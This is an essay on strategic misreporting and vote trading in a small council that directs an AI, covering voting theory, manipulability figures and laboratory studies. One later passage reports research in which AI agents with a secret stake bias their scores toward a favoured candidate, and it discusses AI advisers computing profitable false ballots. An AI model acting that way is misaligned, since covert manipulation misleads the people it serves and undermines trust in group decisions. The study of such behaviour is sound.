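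This can happen in a council of three. Suppose Ada's true ranking is Medicine, Defence, Energy, and the others have their usual rankings. Defence is then the majority winner. If Ada pretends to prefer Energy to Defence, the three reports form the familiar cycle. If the council falls back on Medicine when there is no majority winner, Ada gets her favourite.

The AI could also remove the incentive to misreport by picking a member at random and carrying out whichever order that member names as their favourite.

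### Ties

The most common technical objection is to the assumption that a rule always names exactly one winner. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, points out that no natural voting rule does this without a tie-breaking rule. Nurmi thinks the theorem is much less dramatic than it first appears, because it applies directly to very few systems in use.

The theorem still applies to a rule that can produce ties if the tie-break is fixed. If ties always go to Energy, or to the chair's favourite, the rule and the tie-break together pick one winner. Ties are harder to deal with when someone resolves them later in a way members can't predict. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, give the example of the American presidential election of 1824, which the House of Representatives had to settle. The House's choice surprised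 some voters more than others. A council that left ties to the AI's judgement might be in a similar position.

Whether anyone can manipulate such a rule depends on what counts as a gain. One such rule picks the majority winner if there is one and otherwise declares all the orders tied. According to Nurmi, Peter Gärdenfors showed in 1976 that this rule is immune to misreporting when rankings are strict. But Duggan and Schwartz explain that Gärdenfors's test counts a change as a gain only if the member's ranking alone is enough to show that the new result is better. Ada's ranking isn't enough to show that she gains by replacing a certain win for Defence, her second choice, with a three-way tie, because someone with the same ranking might sensibly prefer the certain win.

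Duggan and Schwartz count more lies as profitable. For them, a lie is profitable if, whatever odds the member gives to each tied order, some strength of preference consistent with the member's ranking would make it worthwhile. In effect, the lie must improve either the best or the worst possible result. Ada's lie that produces a three-way tie passes this test because it makes Medicine, her favourite, a possible result. In the original cycle, where an honest Ada faces a three-way tie, she could instead report Energy first. This would make Energy the majority winner and rule out Defence, her worst result.

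With this test, Duggan and Schwartz prove that every rule for three or more orders is open to misreporting if it meets three conditions:

- Each order is among the winners in at least one profile.
- No member's favourite is always the sole winner.
- There is no tie when all members report the same ranking, or when one member differs from the rest only by swapping the top two orders.

The third condition is demanding for a council of two, as Duggan and Schwartz admit, but in a council of three or more it rules out ties only when nearly everyone agrees. Without it, a rule could remove the incentive to lie by declaring Ada's and Ben's favourites tied whenever they differed, but the AI would then have no order to follow in most of the cases where the council needed a rule. Allowing ties therefore seems to offer very little escape from the theorem.

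### Compromise, persuasion and threats

In the theorem, "misreporting" means any report that differs from one's true wishes, even if everybody knows about it. Suppose Ada and Ben openly agree to vote for Energy. Ada's vote doesn't match her first choice, so it counts as misreporting, but she has deceived nobody. They might also compromise without misreporting, for example by adding an order to the menu that splits the year between Medicine and Energy, then ranking it honestly.

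Persuasion changes what other members want. If Ada shows Chen evidence that the Defence project would fail, and Chen then ranks Medicine first, Chen's new report is honest. A threat changes the consequences of an order. Suppose Ben says he will go to the press if Medicine wins. Ada may then honestly prefer Energy to Medicine followed by a scandal. A strategy-proof rule doesn't protect against either. Dictatorship is strategy-proof, for example, but other members can still persuade or blackmail the dictator.

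Voters can still deceive each other when none of them can gain by voting against their own preference. Dowding and van Hees give the example of a two-candidate election, in which supporters of the weaker candidate could pretend to back the favourite so that the favourite's real supporters think the race is won and stay at home. In a council of three, a missing vote could easily decide the result.

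### Is misreporting wrong?

Most writers on voting treat manipulation as a defect, though Laiho (2026) observes in *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* that they often give no explicit argument for this view.

One argument is that an AI acting on false reports serves wishes nobody has. In the first Borda example, suppose Ada and Chen both put Energy last, neither knowing that the other will. Ben expects this and puts Defence first, because only Defence can now stop Medicine. Medicine and Defence tie on four points. If the council breaks the tie in favour of Defence, the AI will spend the year on Defence even though all three members would prefer Energy. Riker went further, arguing that because every voting rule can be manipulated, we can never be sure that a result reflects what voters want.

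Dowding and van Hees summarise other objections to strategic voting from Satterthwaite's doctoral thesis. Members who understand the voting system gain an advantage over those who don't. Everyone wastes effort finding out what the others want, and has reason to hide their own wishes. Voting records no longer show what representatives believe, and results depend on members' guesses about each other.

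Dowding and van Hees reply that much of this strategic voting isn't dishonest. A shopper who buys beer because champagne is too expensive has not lied about preferring beer. Similarly, Ben votes for Defence because Energy cannot win, and he does prefer Defence to Medicine. They call this *sincere manipulation*, in which members get an order chosen by moving it to the top of their rankings. Ada's trick under the Borda count is different because Medicine is already at the top of her ranking, so she can help it only by misreporting where she ranks Energy.

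They prove that a rule never requires the insincere kind exactly when it has a property called top-monotonicity, which means that the winning order still wins if some members move it to the top of their rankings. Plurality usually has this property, but the Borda count does not. Under Borda, Medicine wins after Ada's lie but loses if she returns to her true ranking, even though that ranking also has Medicine at the top.

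Under plurality, voting for something else normally can't help a member get her favourite, but it can if ties leave the current order in place. Suppose a council of four has its AI working on Medicine. Two members vote for Defence, one votes for Energy, and Ada wants to keep Medicine. If she votes for Medicine, Defence wins with two votes. If she votes for Energy, the 2–2 tie keeps the AI on Medicine. Keeping the current order after a tie is a natural rule for a council, but this is a reason to be careful with it.

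Dowding and van Hees blame most of Satterthwaite's other problems on unequal information rather than on manipulation itself. They also see a benefit, because members who hope to vote strategically have to learn how the rule works and what their colleagues want. They think this improves democracy, although they accept that the drawbacks could be very serious in some cases. Manipulation can also correct a poor result. In the first Borda example, Medicine won only because Ada lied, even though two of the three members ranked it first.

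This defence seems persuasive for Ben's vote, but less so for a council whose members rely on superhuman advisers. If an adviser can work out the best false ranking in a second, the member who submits it learns nothing about the other members. Unequal access to advisers would also greatly widen the gap in skill that worried Satterthwaite. Equal access would close that gap, but the council's AI would still act on rankings that might all be false.

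## How often misreporting pays and how hard it is to do

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that misreporting must sometimes benefit a member, but a council choosing a rule also needs to know how often. The usual measure is the *Nitzan–Kelly index*, named after Nitzan (1985) and Kelly (1988). It is the share of all possible profiles in which at least one member could get an order they prefer by misreporting while everyone else is honest.

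The table gives the index for three rules. Bednay and colleagues took the figures from an online database of computer calculations. *Copeland's rule* gives an order one point for each rival it beats in a two-way majority vote, and the order with the most points wins. Ties go to the order that comes first in a fixed list.

| Members | Orders | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16.7% | 23.6% | 11.1% |
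| 10 | 3 | 28.4% | 24.1% | 19.4% |
| 100 | 3 | 13.9% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 5 | 38.9% | 69.1% | 32.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 42.6% | 63.9% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 22.7% | 20.6% | 20.2% |

The first plurality figure is easy to check by hand. If two members share a favourite, it wins, and the third member can't change that. A member can therefore gain by lying only when all three have different favourites, which happens in 48 of the 216 profiles. If ties go to Medicine, it wins in all 48. The member who prefers Energy could elect Defence by voting for it, and the member who prefers Defence could do the same for Energy. Either would gain if they ranked Medicine last. At least one of them does in three-quarters of the 48 profiles, which makes 36 of the 216, or 16.7 per cent.

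Under Copeland's rule, with three members and three orders, a member can gain by misreporting only if the true preferences already form a cycle or the lie creates one. If Defence is the majority winner, the members who prefer Medicine to Defence already vote that way, so lying can't help Medicine in that comparison. They can only make Defence lose to the third order. Twelve of the 216 profiles already contain a cycle, and in another twelve a member can gain by creating one, so misreporting can succeed in 11.1 per cent of profiles.

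Small councils are exposed to misreporting because their votes are close enough for one ballot to matter. With a hundred voters and three orders, the Borda figure falls to 8.3 per cent, even though more people might be able to gain by misreporting. Larger councils aren't always safer, though. Under plurality, the figure rises between three members and ten, presumably because there are more potential misreporters and the results are still close.

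Members can gain by lying more often when the menu of orders is longer, because a lie can change the scores by more. Under the Borda count, ranking a rival order last instead of second lowers its score by one point when there are three orders and by three points when there are five. With three members and five orders, at least one member can gain by lying in more than two-thirds of profiles.

Having an even number of members can also raise the figure sharply. With five orders, adding a fourth member to a council of three raises the Copeland figure from 32.9 to 56.1 per cent, probably because two-way votes can now end 2–2 and a single member can create or break those ties. The figure for Black's rule, which picks the majority winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, falls from 40.9 to 35.7 per cent.

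### What the index leaves out

The index treats every profile as equally likely, the same assumption that exaggerates cycles in large groups. Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, explain that this assumption also makes manipulation easier because it produces narrow margins. They use it because they want to study situations in which manipulation is likely, but they warn that the manipulable situations in a more realistic group might look different.

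A council's true figure could be lower or higher. The plurality figure halves, from 16.7 to 8.3 per cent, if each of three members has a 50 per cent chance of holding one shared ranking and otherwise has a random one, and ties go to the shared favourite. It rises to 22 per cent if each member instead holds one of the three rotated rankings of Ada, Ben and Chen, all equally likely.

The index also ignores groups. Pritchard and Wilson give an example with eight voters and three options under the Borda count, which fits a council well:

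| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, A, B |

A wins with 9 points, against 8 for B and 7 for C. No single member can gain by lying, so the index counts this profile as safe. But if all three members who rank A last put C first instead of B, the winner is C with 10 points, which all three prefer to A.

The index also assumes that one member lies and the rest stay honest, so a profile counts as manipulable even if the others could easily block the lie. And it counts every gain equally. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the gains. It uses 300 generated elections, each with five voters and three to five options, in which a particular voter could gain by lying. The best lie moved the result up that voter's true ranking by 1.26 places on average.

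### What a member needs to know

A lie that helps a voter in one profile can hurt her in another. In the first Borda example, Ada's true ranking of the orders was Medicine, Energy, Defence, and she got Medicine by pretending to like Energy least. That worked because Chen had the same true ranking. Now suppose Ada knows that Ben's ranking is Energy, Defence, Medicine but doesn't know Chen's, and ties still go to Energy.

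| Chen's ranking | Result if Ada is honest | Result if Ada lies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Energy, Defence | Energy | Medicine |
| Medicine, Defence, Energy | Medicine | Medicine |
| Energy, Medicine, Defence | Energy | Energy |
| Energy, Defence, Medicine | Energy | Energy |
| Defence, Medicine, Energy | Energy | Defence |
| Defence, Energy, Medicine | Energy | Defence |

Lying gets Ada her favourite, Medicine, instead of Energy in one case, and her last choice, Defence, instead of Energy in two. If she thinks the six cases equally likely, she should be honest unless she would gain more than twice as much by moving from Energy to Medicine as she would lose by moving from Energy to Defence. So a rule that gives members many chances to gain by lying might still be fairly safe if they know little about each other.

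Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested this by training more than 100,000 small neural networks to cast one member's vote. The elections had between 5 and 21 voters and three to six candidates, and all the other voters were honest. Each network received its voter's strength of preference for every candidate, along with one of six kinds of partial information:

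- how many voters ranked each candidate first
- the candidates' places when sorted by that number
- which candidate won each two-way majority vote
- the margin of each of those votes
- the margins sorted by size, without the numbers
- who would win if everyone were honest.

The network then chose a ranking to submit. Its score was the average change in its voter's satisfaction compared with honest voting, as a share of the gap in satisfaction between that voter's best and worst candidates. For comparison, Holliday and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot and always found the best lie.

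They tested eight rules: plurality, the Borda count, instant run-off, and five that always choose a majority winner when one exists (Black's rule, Minimax, Nanson, Split Cycle and Stable Voting). *Minimax* picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest. *Nanson* repeatedly drops candidates with below-average Borda scores. *Split Cycle* discards the narrowest majority in every cycle and picks whoever is left unbeaten. *Stable Voting* refines Split Cycle to produce fewer ties.

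The Borda count and plurality were easy to exploit. Even quite small networks learned to profit against Borda, and knowing who won each two-way vote was enough information to do so. Black's rule was also partly vulnerable, because it uses Borda when there is no majority winner.

Instant run-off was much harder to exploit with partial information, although the ideal manipulator gained more under it than under some of the other rules. A network given only the winner of an honest vote got 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant run-off. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. With the same information, the average gain under these two rules was negative or barely above zero.

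The results also depended on how the voters' preferences were generated. The networks gained most from misreporting when preferences were random, and less when every ranking was a noisy copy of a common one. They gained least when voters and candidates were points on a two-dimensional map, as in the council's choice about research speed and sharing. In that case, even the best networks could not gain under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

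As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks got a smaller share of that gain. Some rules were again harder to manipulate with an odd number of voters. Stable Voting, for example, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more manipulable with 10.

For a council with superhuman advisers, the ideal manipulator is probably the more relevant benchmark. Instant run-off relies on manipulators not knowing how others will vote, and an adviser that could predict every colleague's ballot would remove that protection. Minimax and Split Cycle look safer because they offer smaller gains even to a manipulator who knows everything. *Manipulability measures of common social choice functions* (Smith 1999) supports this. It compares the Borda count, plurality and rules based on Minimax and the uncovered set, using four measures of manipulability and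 small numbers of voters. The rules based on Minimax and the uncovered set were relatively immune whether the manipulator knew all of the others' preferences or none of them. The Borda count was especially vulnerable to a manipulator who knew them all.

Under some rules, though, a member can work out whether a false ballot would help her without seeing the other ballots. Veselova (2016), in *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?*, proves that publishing only the point totals from an honest poll leaves plurality and Borda exactly as manipulable as publishing every ballot. In the first Borda example, the honest totals were 4 for Medicine, 4 for Energy and 1 for Defence. Ada contributed 2, 1 and 0 of those points, so she knows the others gave 2, 3 and 1. She can add the points from any false ranking to these numbers and see which option would win. Under instant run-off, totals aren't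 enough, because a changed ballot may change which option is eliminated and where the votes go next.

Keeping the totals secret therefore protects a Borda count against misreporting, but only if nobody can estimate them. A council that held a practice vote and announced the scores would lose that protection.

### Is a good lie too hard to compute?

Even a fully informed member has to find a false ranking that gets them a better result. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began to study whether this could be hard enough to protect a voting rule from manipulation. As Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recount, Bartholdi and Orlin then showed that it can be under single transferable vote, which is called instant run-off when there is one winner.

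The resistance rests on a proof that finding a successful lie is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. But the proof concerns how the work grows as the menu gets longer, and it implies little about short menus. With five orders there are only 120 possible rankings, so a member's computer can try them all. With ten orders there are about 3.6 million, which a computer checking a billion a second would finish almost at once. With twenty orders the same computer would need about 77 years.

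A council with a long menu still couldn't rely on this, because there are usually shortcuts. Under the Borda count, a member who wants to elect Energy should rank it first, then rank its rivals from fewest points to most, counting only the points from other members. If that ranking fails, every other ranking will too, except possibly when there are ties. The member therefore needs to test only one ranking for each order on the menu.

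Instant run-off also has a shortcut when the council is small. Orders that nobody ranks first are eliminated before any others, and eliminating them transfers no votes. Suppose a council of five has a hundred orders to choose from. Four of the members have at most four favourites between them, so only the fifth member's first choice and ranking of those favourites can affect the result. That leaves at most 2,328 ballots to try.

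Hardness proofs also concern the worst case, but a manipulator only needs a lie that works in the current election. Manipulating the Nanson voting rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, yet Holliday and colleagues found that neural networks learned to benefit from manipulating it under two of their three models of voters' preferences.

Recent results in computer science change little here. Whether fast methods exist for all these problems is the P versus NP question, which remains open, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true.

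Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm covers this family of logic problems but not every problem of comparable difficulty. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for instance. It is also impractical, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it searches through every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. The proofs that manipulation is NP-hard still stand because they don't depend on the refuted hypothesis, but they never protected a five-order menu.

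### When people could gain by lying

People sometimes misreport their preferences when they can't gain from it, and report honestly when they could gain by lying. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from experiments on matching mechanisms, which use people's rankings to assign them to places, such as doctors to hospitals or children to schools. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews this work. Even when honesty is a participant's best strategy whatever the others do, some people misreport because they fail to see this, distrust the mechanism or find it too complicated. In recent experiments, participants reported honestly at high rates under a different mechanism, although it sometimes rewards lying.

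Members of the experimental committees described earlier also seem to have passed up chances to be strategic, both when dividing money and when facing a chair with a casting vote. Treating these habits as a safeguard for the council would be risky, because they seem to come partly from the difficulty of working out when lying would help them, and an adviser that worked this out for members would remove that difficulty. The adviser might well reduce pointless lies, since it could explain when honesty is safe, but it would also find the helpful lies that people now miss. Any principled reluctance to lie and the fear of being caught might survive.

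### Language models as voters and advisers

Language models can already vote and advise on votes, but direct evidence about how they misreport is limited. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have built a suitable test. It gives a model its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break, then compares the model's ballot with every ballot it could have cast. The model can get a better result by lying in only half of the 600 elections, so the test can also detect lies that gain it nothing. Four versions of the prompt ask the model to vote sincerely, get the best result, remember the importance of honest voting, or act as an expert in social choice.

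The paper reports baselines but no results for language models. A ballot picked at random succeeds in 22 per cent of the elections where misreporting can help. The rate is 30 per cent under instant run-off and 13 per cent under the Borda count. Borda offers many opportunities to gain by misreporting, but a member who guesses will usually miss them, so good advice is more useful.

Hoshino and colleagues had current language models act for participants in simulated job and school markets. Under two common matching mechanisms, the models reported their preferences truthfully at substantially higher rates than human subjects had in comparable experiments. But the models were not always more truthful under a mechanism where lying never helps than under one where it sometimes does. This suggests that they weren't simply calculating whether lying would help, and an adviser instructed to get the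 best result for its member might behave quite differently.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, studied a setting closer to a council. Five AI agents scored four candidates privately, held two rounds of discussion and then scored the candidates again. One agent had a secret tie to one of the candidates. Zaman and colleagues tested six leading models in this role, in 1,080 scenarios, and measured how far the agent's first, private scores favoured its candidate over comparable ones.

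The quality of the candidates affected this bias most, about 1.8 times as much as the wording of the agent's instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. The size of the reward mattered less than either. Telling advisers to be honest therefore seems useful but not sufficient, and a council should probably test them on orders that the members they advise badly want but can't win honestly.

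Testing them on other tasks may not help much. Across five of the study's tasks, which included bargaining, debate and sales, a model's manipulation ranking on one task was almost unrelated to its ranking on another. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

### What shared logs of advice would change

The committee in *AI 2027* keeps open logs of its members' conversations with the AI. These logs have two opposing effects when a member uses the AI to plan a false ranking.

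They make lying riskier for a member's reputation. If Ada asks the AI how to get Medicine and it suggests putting Energy last, Ben can read the exchange. But reading it may not help him stop her, because in the first Borda example no ballot he could cast would do so. He would have to respond another way, such as by persuading Chen, demanding a new vote or punishing Ada in a later decision.

Council members can also use the logs to learn what the others want. Ada's lie was a poor bet when she knew nothing about Chen's ranking. But if Chen has discussed it frankly with the AI, Ada can look it up and lie knowing she will gain. Logs could weaken instant run-off in particular, since its resistance to manipulation depends heavily on manipulators not knowing the other members' rankings.

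Open logs might even help liars avoid accidents. In the earlier case, all three preferred Energy to Defence, but Defence could beat it because Ada and Chen had each put Energy last without knowing that the other would. If they had read each other's plans, one of them could have stayed honest, and Medicine would then have won whatever Ben did.

Much of this depends on when members can read the logs. If the council sealed the logs until after each vote, members' conversations would still be exposed later, but nobody could use that day's conversations to plan a ballot. Sealing would work less well for a council that votes on similar questions every week, because members could learn most of what they needed from last week's logs. Members who expected colleagues to read the logs might also lie to the AI about what they want, much as people can distort the examples an AI learns from.

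Even perfect logs of requests to the AI would miss some misreported rankings, because a member who already knows the other ballots can test all 120 rankings of five orders on an ordinary laptop without asking the AI. The main thing worth watching for in the logs is help with predicting how colleagues will vote.

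## Vote trading between members

A council usually has several questions before it, so a member can trade their vote on a question that matters little to them for a colleague's vote on one that matters a lot. This is *vote trading*, also called logrolling. In the earlier examples, the council chose one order from several. Here it decides each order by a separate yes-or-no majority vote, and the AI can carry out any combination.

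Suppose the council is considering two orders, X and Y. The table shows how many points each possible result is worth to each member, assuming a point has the same value for all three.

| Result | Ada | Ben | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X alone | +5 | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Y alone | −1 | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| Both | +4 | +4 | −6 | +2 |

If everyone votes sincerely, only Ada supports X and only Ben supports Y, so both orders fail. If Ada votes for Y in return for Ben's vote for X, both orders pass 2–1. Ada and Ben gain 4 points each, Chen loses 6, and the council as a whole gains 2. If Chen lost 5 points from each order instead of 3, Ada and Ben would still gain 4 each and have the same reason to trade, but the council as a whole would lose 2.

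In a trade, Ada misreports her preferences by voting for an order she doesn't want. Unlike the misreporting in the last two sections, she can't gain from this alone. If only Ada switched her vote, Y would pass and she would lose a point. Her preferences are *separable*, meaning her view of Y doesn't depend on whether X passes. According to Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, John Ferejohn showed that when everyone's preferences are separable and every question is yes-or-no, a member acting alone does best by voting sincerely. Two members can therefore exploit a procedure together even if it is strategy-proof for individuals.

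Compromise and bribery also differ from vote trading. In a compromise, Ada would change X until Ben preferred it to nothing. In a bribe, she would give him something outside the council's decisions, such as money or a job, in return for his vote.

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, studied trades between two members. Miller summarises their conditions for such a trade:

- The two members disagree on both questions.
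- Each is in the majority on one question and in the minority on the other.
- Each cares more about the question they are losing.
- Each has a decisive vote in the majority they would leave.

The last condition requires close votes, which are more common in a small council than in a parliament.

### The cycle behind the trade

The four possible results in the example contain a preference cycle. Ada and Ben prefer both orders to neither, Ben and Chen prefer neither to X alone, and Ada and Chen prefer X alone to both. The cycle exists whether Chen loses 3 points or 5 from each order, so it doesn't show whether the trade is good for the council.

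Miller sets out the general theorem. Suppose the number of members is odd, their preferences are separable, nobody is indifferent between any two results, and members vote yes or no on each order. If a majority prefers the result of a trade to the result of sincere voting, the possible results contain a cycle and none is a majority winner.

When a majority prefers the traded result to the sincere one, majority preferences form a cycle. The traded result decides some orders against the majority's wishes. If the council reversed those decisions one at a time, each reversal would win a vote, because preferences are separable and the majority that wants a reversal wants it whatever else has passed. The last reversal produces the sincere result, but a majority prefers the traded result to that, which completes the cycle. Only the sincere result can be a majority winner, because any other result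 includes a decision the majority opposes and would lose to the same result with that decision reversed.

The economist Gordon Tullock had claimed the opposite in 1962, writing that the problem of cyclical majorities "vanishes" if vote trading is the norm. Koehler went further than Miller in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, claiming that the conditions for trading and for cycles are logically equivalent. Miller shows that this is true in a council of three, where any two traders are a majority, but not in larger councils. Adding two members, Dana and Eli, to the example gives essentially Miller's counterexample.

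| Order | Ada | Ben | Chen | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +5 | −1 | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| Y | −1 | +5 | −3 | −3 | +1 |
| Both | +4 | +4 | −6 | −2 | −2 |

Each order has two supporters and fails 3–2 on sincere votes. Ada and Ben can again pass both by trading votes, but this time the trade lets two members overrule three. Chen, Dana and Eli all prefer passing neither order to passing both, so "neither" is the majority winner and there is no cycle.

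The theorem also depends on separable preferences, an assumption that Miller calls quite restrictive and often implausible. It seems especially doubtful here, because many orders would draw on the same limited computing power or work only in combination. Suppose most members want a power station and a data centre together, but think either would be useless without the other. If they expect both projects to fail, they may vote both down. An agreement to support both would then produce the majority winner, with no cycle involved.

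### The case for trading

Tullock and James Buchanan made the best-known defence of vote trading in a book chapter that Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting* reproduces. A simple majority vote gives equal weight to someone who passionately opposes a measure and someone who slightly favours it. Both could gain if the opponent could offer the supporter something in return for their vote. Buchanan and Tullock add that trading changes a result only when the minority cares more than the majority, since an equally keen majority could match any offer.

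This defence works in the example where Chen loses 3 points from each order. Ada gains more from X than Ben and Chen together lose, yet sincere voting rejects it, and trading lets it pass. But the minority only has to care more than the members whose votes it needs, who may not include everyone who opposes it. When Chen loses 5 points from each order, Ben still gives up little by trading his vote, and Ada doesn't need Chen's.

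Buchanan and Tullock imagined a township of a hundred farmers who vote on repairs to each local road and share the cost through a general tax. Only four or five farmers depend on any one road, so the farmers would reject every repair if they voted on each road separately. If they trade votes, the roads get repaired, but the township spends too much. Each farmer needs the support of only a bare majority, and so considers the cost of the repairs in their own deals but ignores the cost of those in other people's deals.

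Suppose each member of a five-person council wants the AI to carry out a different project. Each project gives 8 points to the member who wants it and takes 2 points from every member, including that one. Each member agrees to swap votes with the two colleagues sitting next to them at a round table, expecting to gain 8 points and lose 6 from the three projects they vote for. But every project now has three votes, so all five pass, and each member gains 8 points and loses 10.

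Buchanan and Tullock considered one remedy, an agreed formula for deciding when a road needs repair. They thought this could work for similar projects, but that a formula for weighing irrigation against foreign aid or harbour dredging was "inconceivable". A superintelligence could estimate the effects of very different orders, which makes such a formula more conceivable. The council would still have to agree on how to compare one member's gains with another's losses.

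### The paradox of vote trading

Riker and Brams accepted that trades help the traders, but pointed out that they can harm everyone else. If all members trade, each will sometimes be left out of a trade, and the losses can exceed the gains. Six orders are enough to show this for Ada, Ben and Chen.

| Order | Ada | Ben | Chen | Who trades to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −1 | −5 | Ada and Ben |
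| 2 | −1 | +5 | −5 | Ada and Ben |
| 3 | −5 | +5 | −1 | Ben and Chen |
| 4 | −5 | −1 | +5 | Ben and Chen |
| 5 | +5 | −5 | −1 | Ada and Chen |
| 6 | −1 | −5 | +5 | Ada and Chen |
| All six | −2 | −2 | −2 | |

Every order has one supporter, so sincere voting rejects all six and everyone gets 0. Each pair of members can then trade votes on its two orders, which gains each of them 4 points. After all three trades, every member has gained 8 points as a trader and lost 10 as an outsider, for a total of −2. Refusing to trade wouldn't help Ada, because she would give up her own gains and still lose 10 points from the deal between Ben and Chen. Two members could still gain by breaking their promises to the third. Ada and Ben, for example, would each gain 6 points by voting down orders 4 and 6. But if the trades are binding, no two members control the votes needed to make a change that helps them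 both, so all three would have to agree to undo the trades.

Changing every −5 in the table to −3 reverses the conclusion, and each member finishes 2 points ahead. At −4, each member breaks even. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society, while systematic trading may bring about the paradox. In this example, though, the size of the outsider's loss matters more than how often members trade, because with losses of 5 even a single trade lowers the council's total.

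Riker and Brams wanted, in part, to explain a failure that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had described in 1935. American legislators writing a tariff law had meant to favour a few deserving industries, but they protected so many that the policy no longer made sense.

### Where trading stops

Each trade changes which orders will pass, so it can give other members a reason to trade. For decades, it was an open question whether this process ever ends. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, answered it with a model in which votes are like paper ballots, each marked with the order it applies to. Members exchange ballots whenever doing so would immediately give everyone involved a better result, without considering what others might do next. A vote allocation is *stable* when no group can gain from another exchange.

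They prove that if preferences are separable, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation, for any odd number of members and any number of orders. If every beneficial trade has some chance of happening, trading is certain to stop eventually.

The proof scores each member by multiplying the number of votes they hold on each order by how strongly they care about it, then adding up the results. Ada starts the two-order example with one vote on X and one on Y, so her score is 5 + 1 = 6. After trading, she holds two votes on X, and her score is 10. In a simple trade like this, both members' scores rise because they exchange votes they value less for votes they value more. The council has a limited number of votes, so scores can't keep rising and trading must stop. Trades involving larger groups or several votes at once can lower a score, but Casella and Palfrey show that some sequence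 of trades contains only a limited number of such drops.

If groups of any size can trade, the final result is never one that all members would swap for the same alternative, since they could all join in one more trade. If only pairs can trade, the paradox remains possible, and pairs can also miss deals that would help everyone. In an example from Casella and Palfrey (2015), *Trading Votes for Votes. A Decentralized Matching Algorithm*, each of five members has one order that gives them 10 points and takes 1 point from every other member. If all five orders passed, each member would gain 6 points. But each order fails 4–1, so no pair has enough votes to change an outcome.

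Casella and Palfrey also asked whether trading ends at the majority winner when there is one. It always does if the council has three members or is voting on only two orders. With three members, no two will agree to a trade, because they would be a majority and no majority prefers anything to the majority winner. With two orders, trades can lead away from the majority winner, but further trades lead back to it. After Ada and Ben pass both orders in the five-member example, Dana can give Eli her vote on X in exchange for his vote on Y. Both orders then fail again, which raises Dana and Eli from −2 to 0, and no further trade is possible.

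With at least five members and three orders, trading can end somewhere else. This is Casella and Palfrey's example:

| Member | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| Member 2 | −7 | +1 | +4 |
| Member 3 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| Member 4 | −1 | +4 | −2 |
| Member 5 | +4 | −1 | +2 |

Sincere voting passes all three orders 3–2, and this result is the majority winner. Three trades then follow:

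1. Member 2 gives member 3 a vote on B in exchange for a vote on A. Both of those orders now fail.
2. Members 4 and 5 exchange votes on the same two orders, which makes both pass again.
3. Member 1 gives member 3 a vote on B in exchange for a vote on C. Only A passes.

Trading stops there, because member 3 now holds three of the five votes on B and won't give them up for anything the others can offer. Members 2, 4 and 5 would all prefer the original result. The council's total has fallen from 5 points to 1, even though both traders gained from each exchange. A council of three that trades votes is therefore safer in one respect than a council of five, because its trades can never overturn a majority winner.

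### Trading in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey tested the theory in November 2014 on 85 Columbia University students, who earned $36 on average. They reported the results in *Trading Votes for Votes: An Experimental Study* (2017) and published them in 2021 as *Trading Votes for Votes: A Laboratory Study*. The students formed committees of five and could see how many points each order was worth to every member. They had two or three minutes to trade by computer before voting. A member could offer a vote on one order in exchange for a vote on another. If a colleague accepted, the first member saw what the trade would do and then confirmed or rejected it.

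The committees voted on either two orders or three, and the three-order version used two sets of preferences. They averaged between two and three trades per round, and 96 per cent of them made at least one. Trading ended in a stable allocation 76 per cent of the time with two orders and 64 per cent with three. In all 29 cases where the theory predicted a change in a member's votes on an order, the average holding moved in the predicted direction.

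The theory predicted individual trades and final decisions less well. More than half of the trades did not immediately benefit both traders. Many students gathered votes on the orders they cared about most even when this changed nothing, perhaps to protect themselves against later trades. This often left the decisions as they would have been without trading. Such caution helps the majority winner, because only the result of sincere voting can be the majority winner. But this caution may partly reflect how hard it is to predict other people's trades, which would be easier for members with superhuman advisers.

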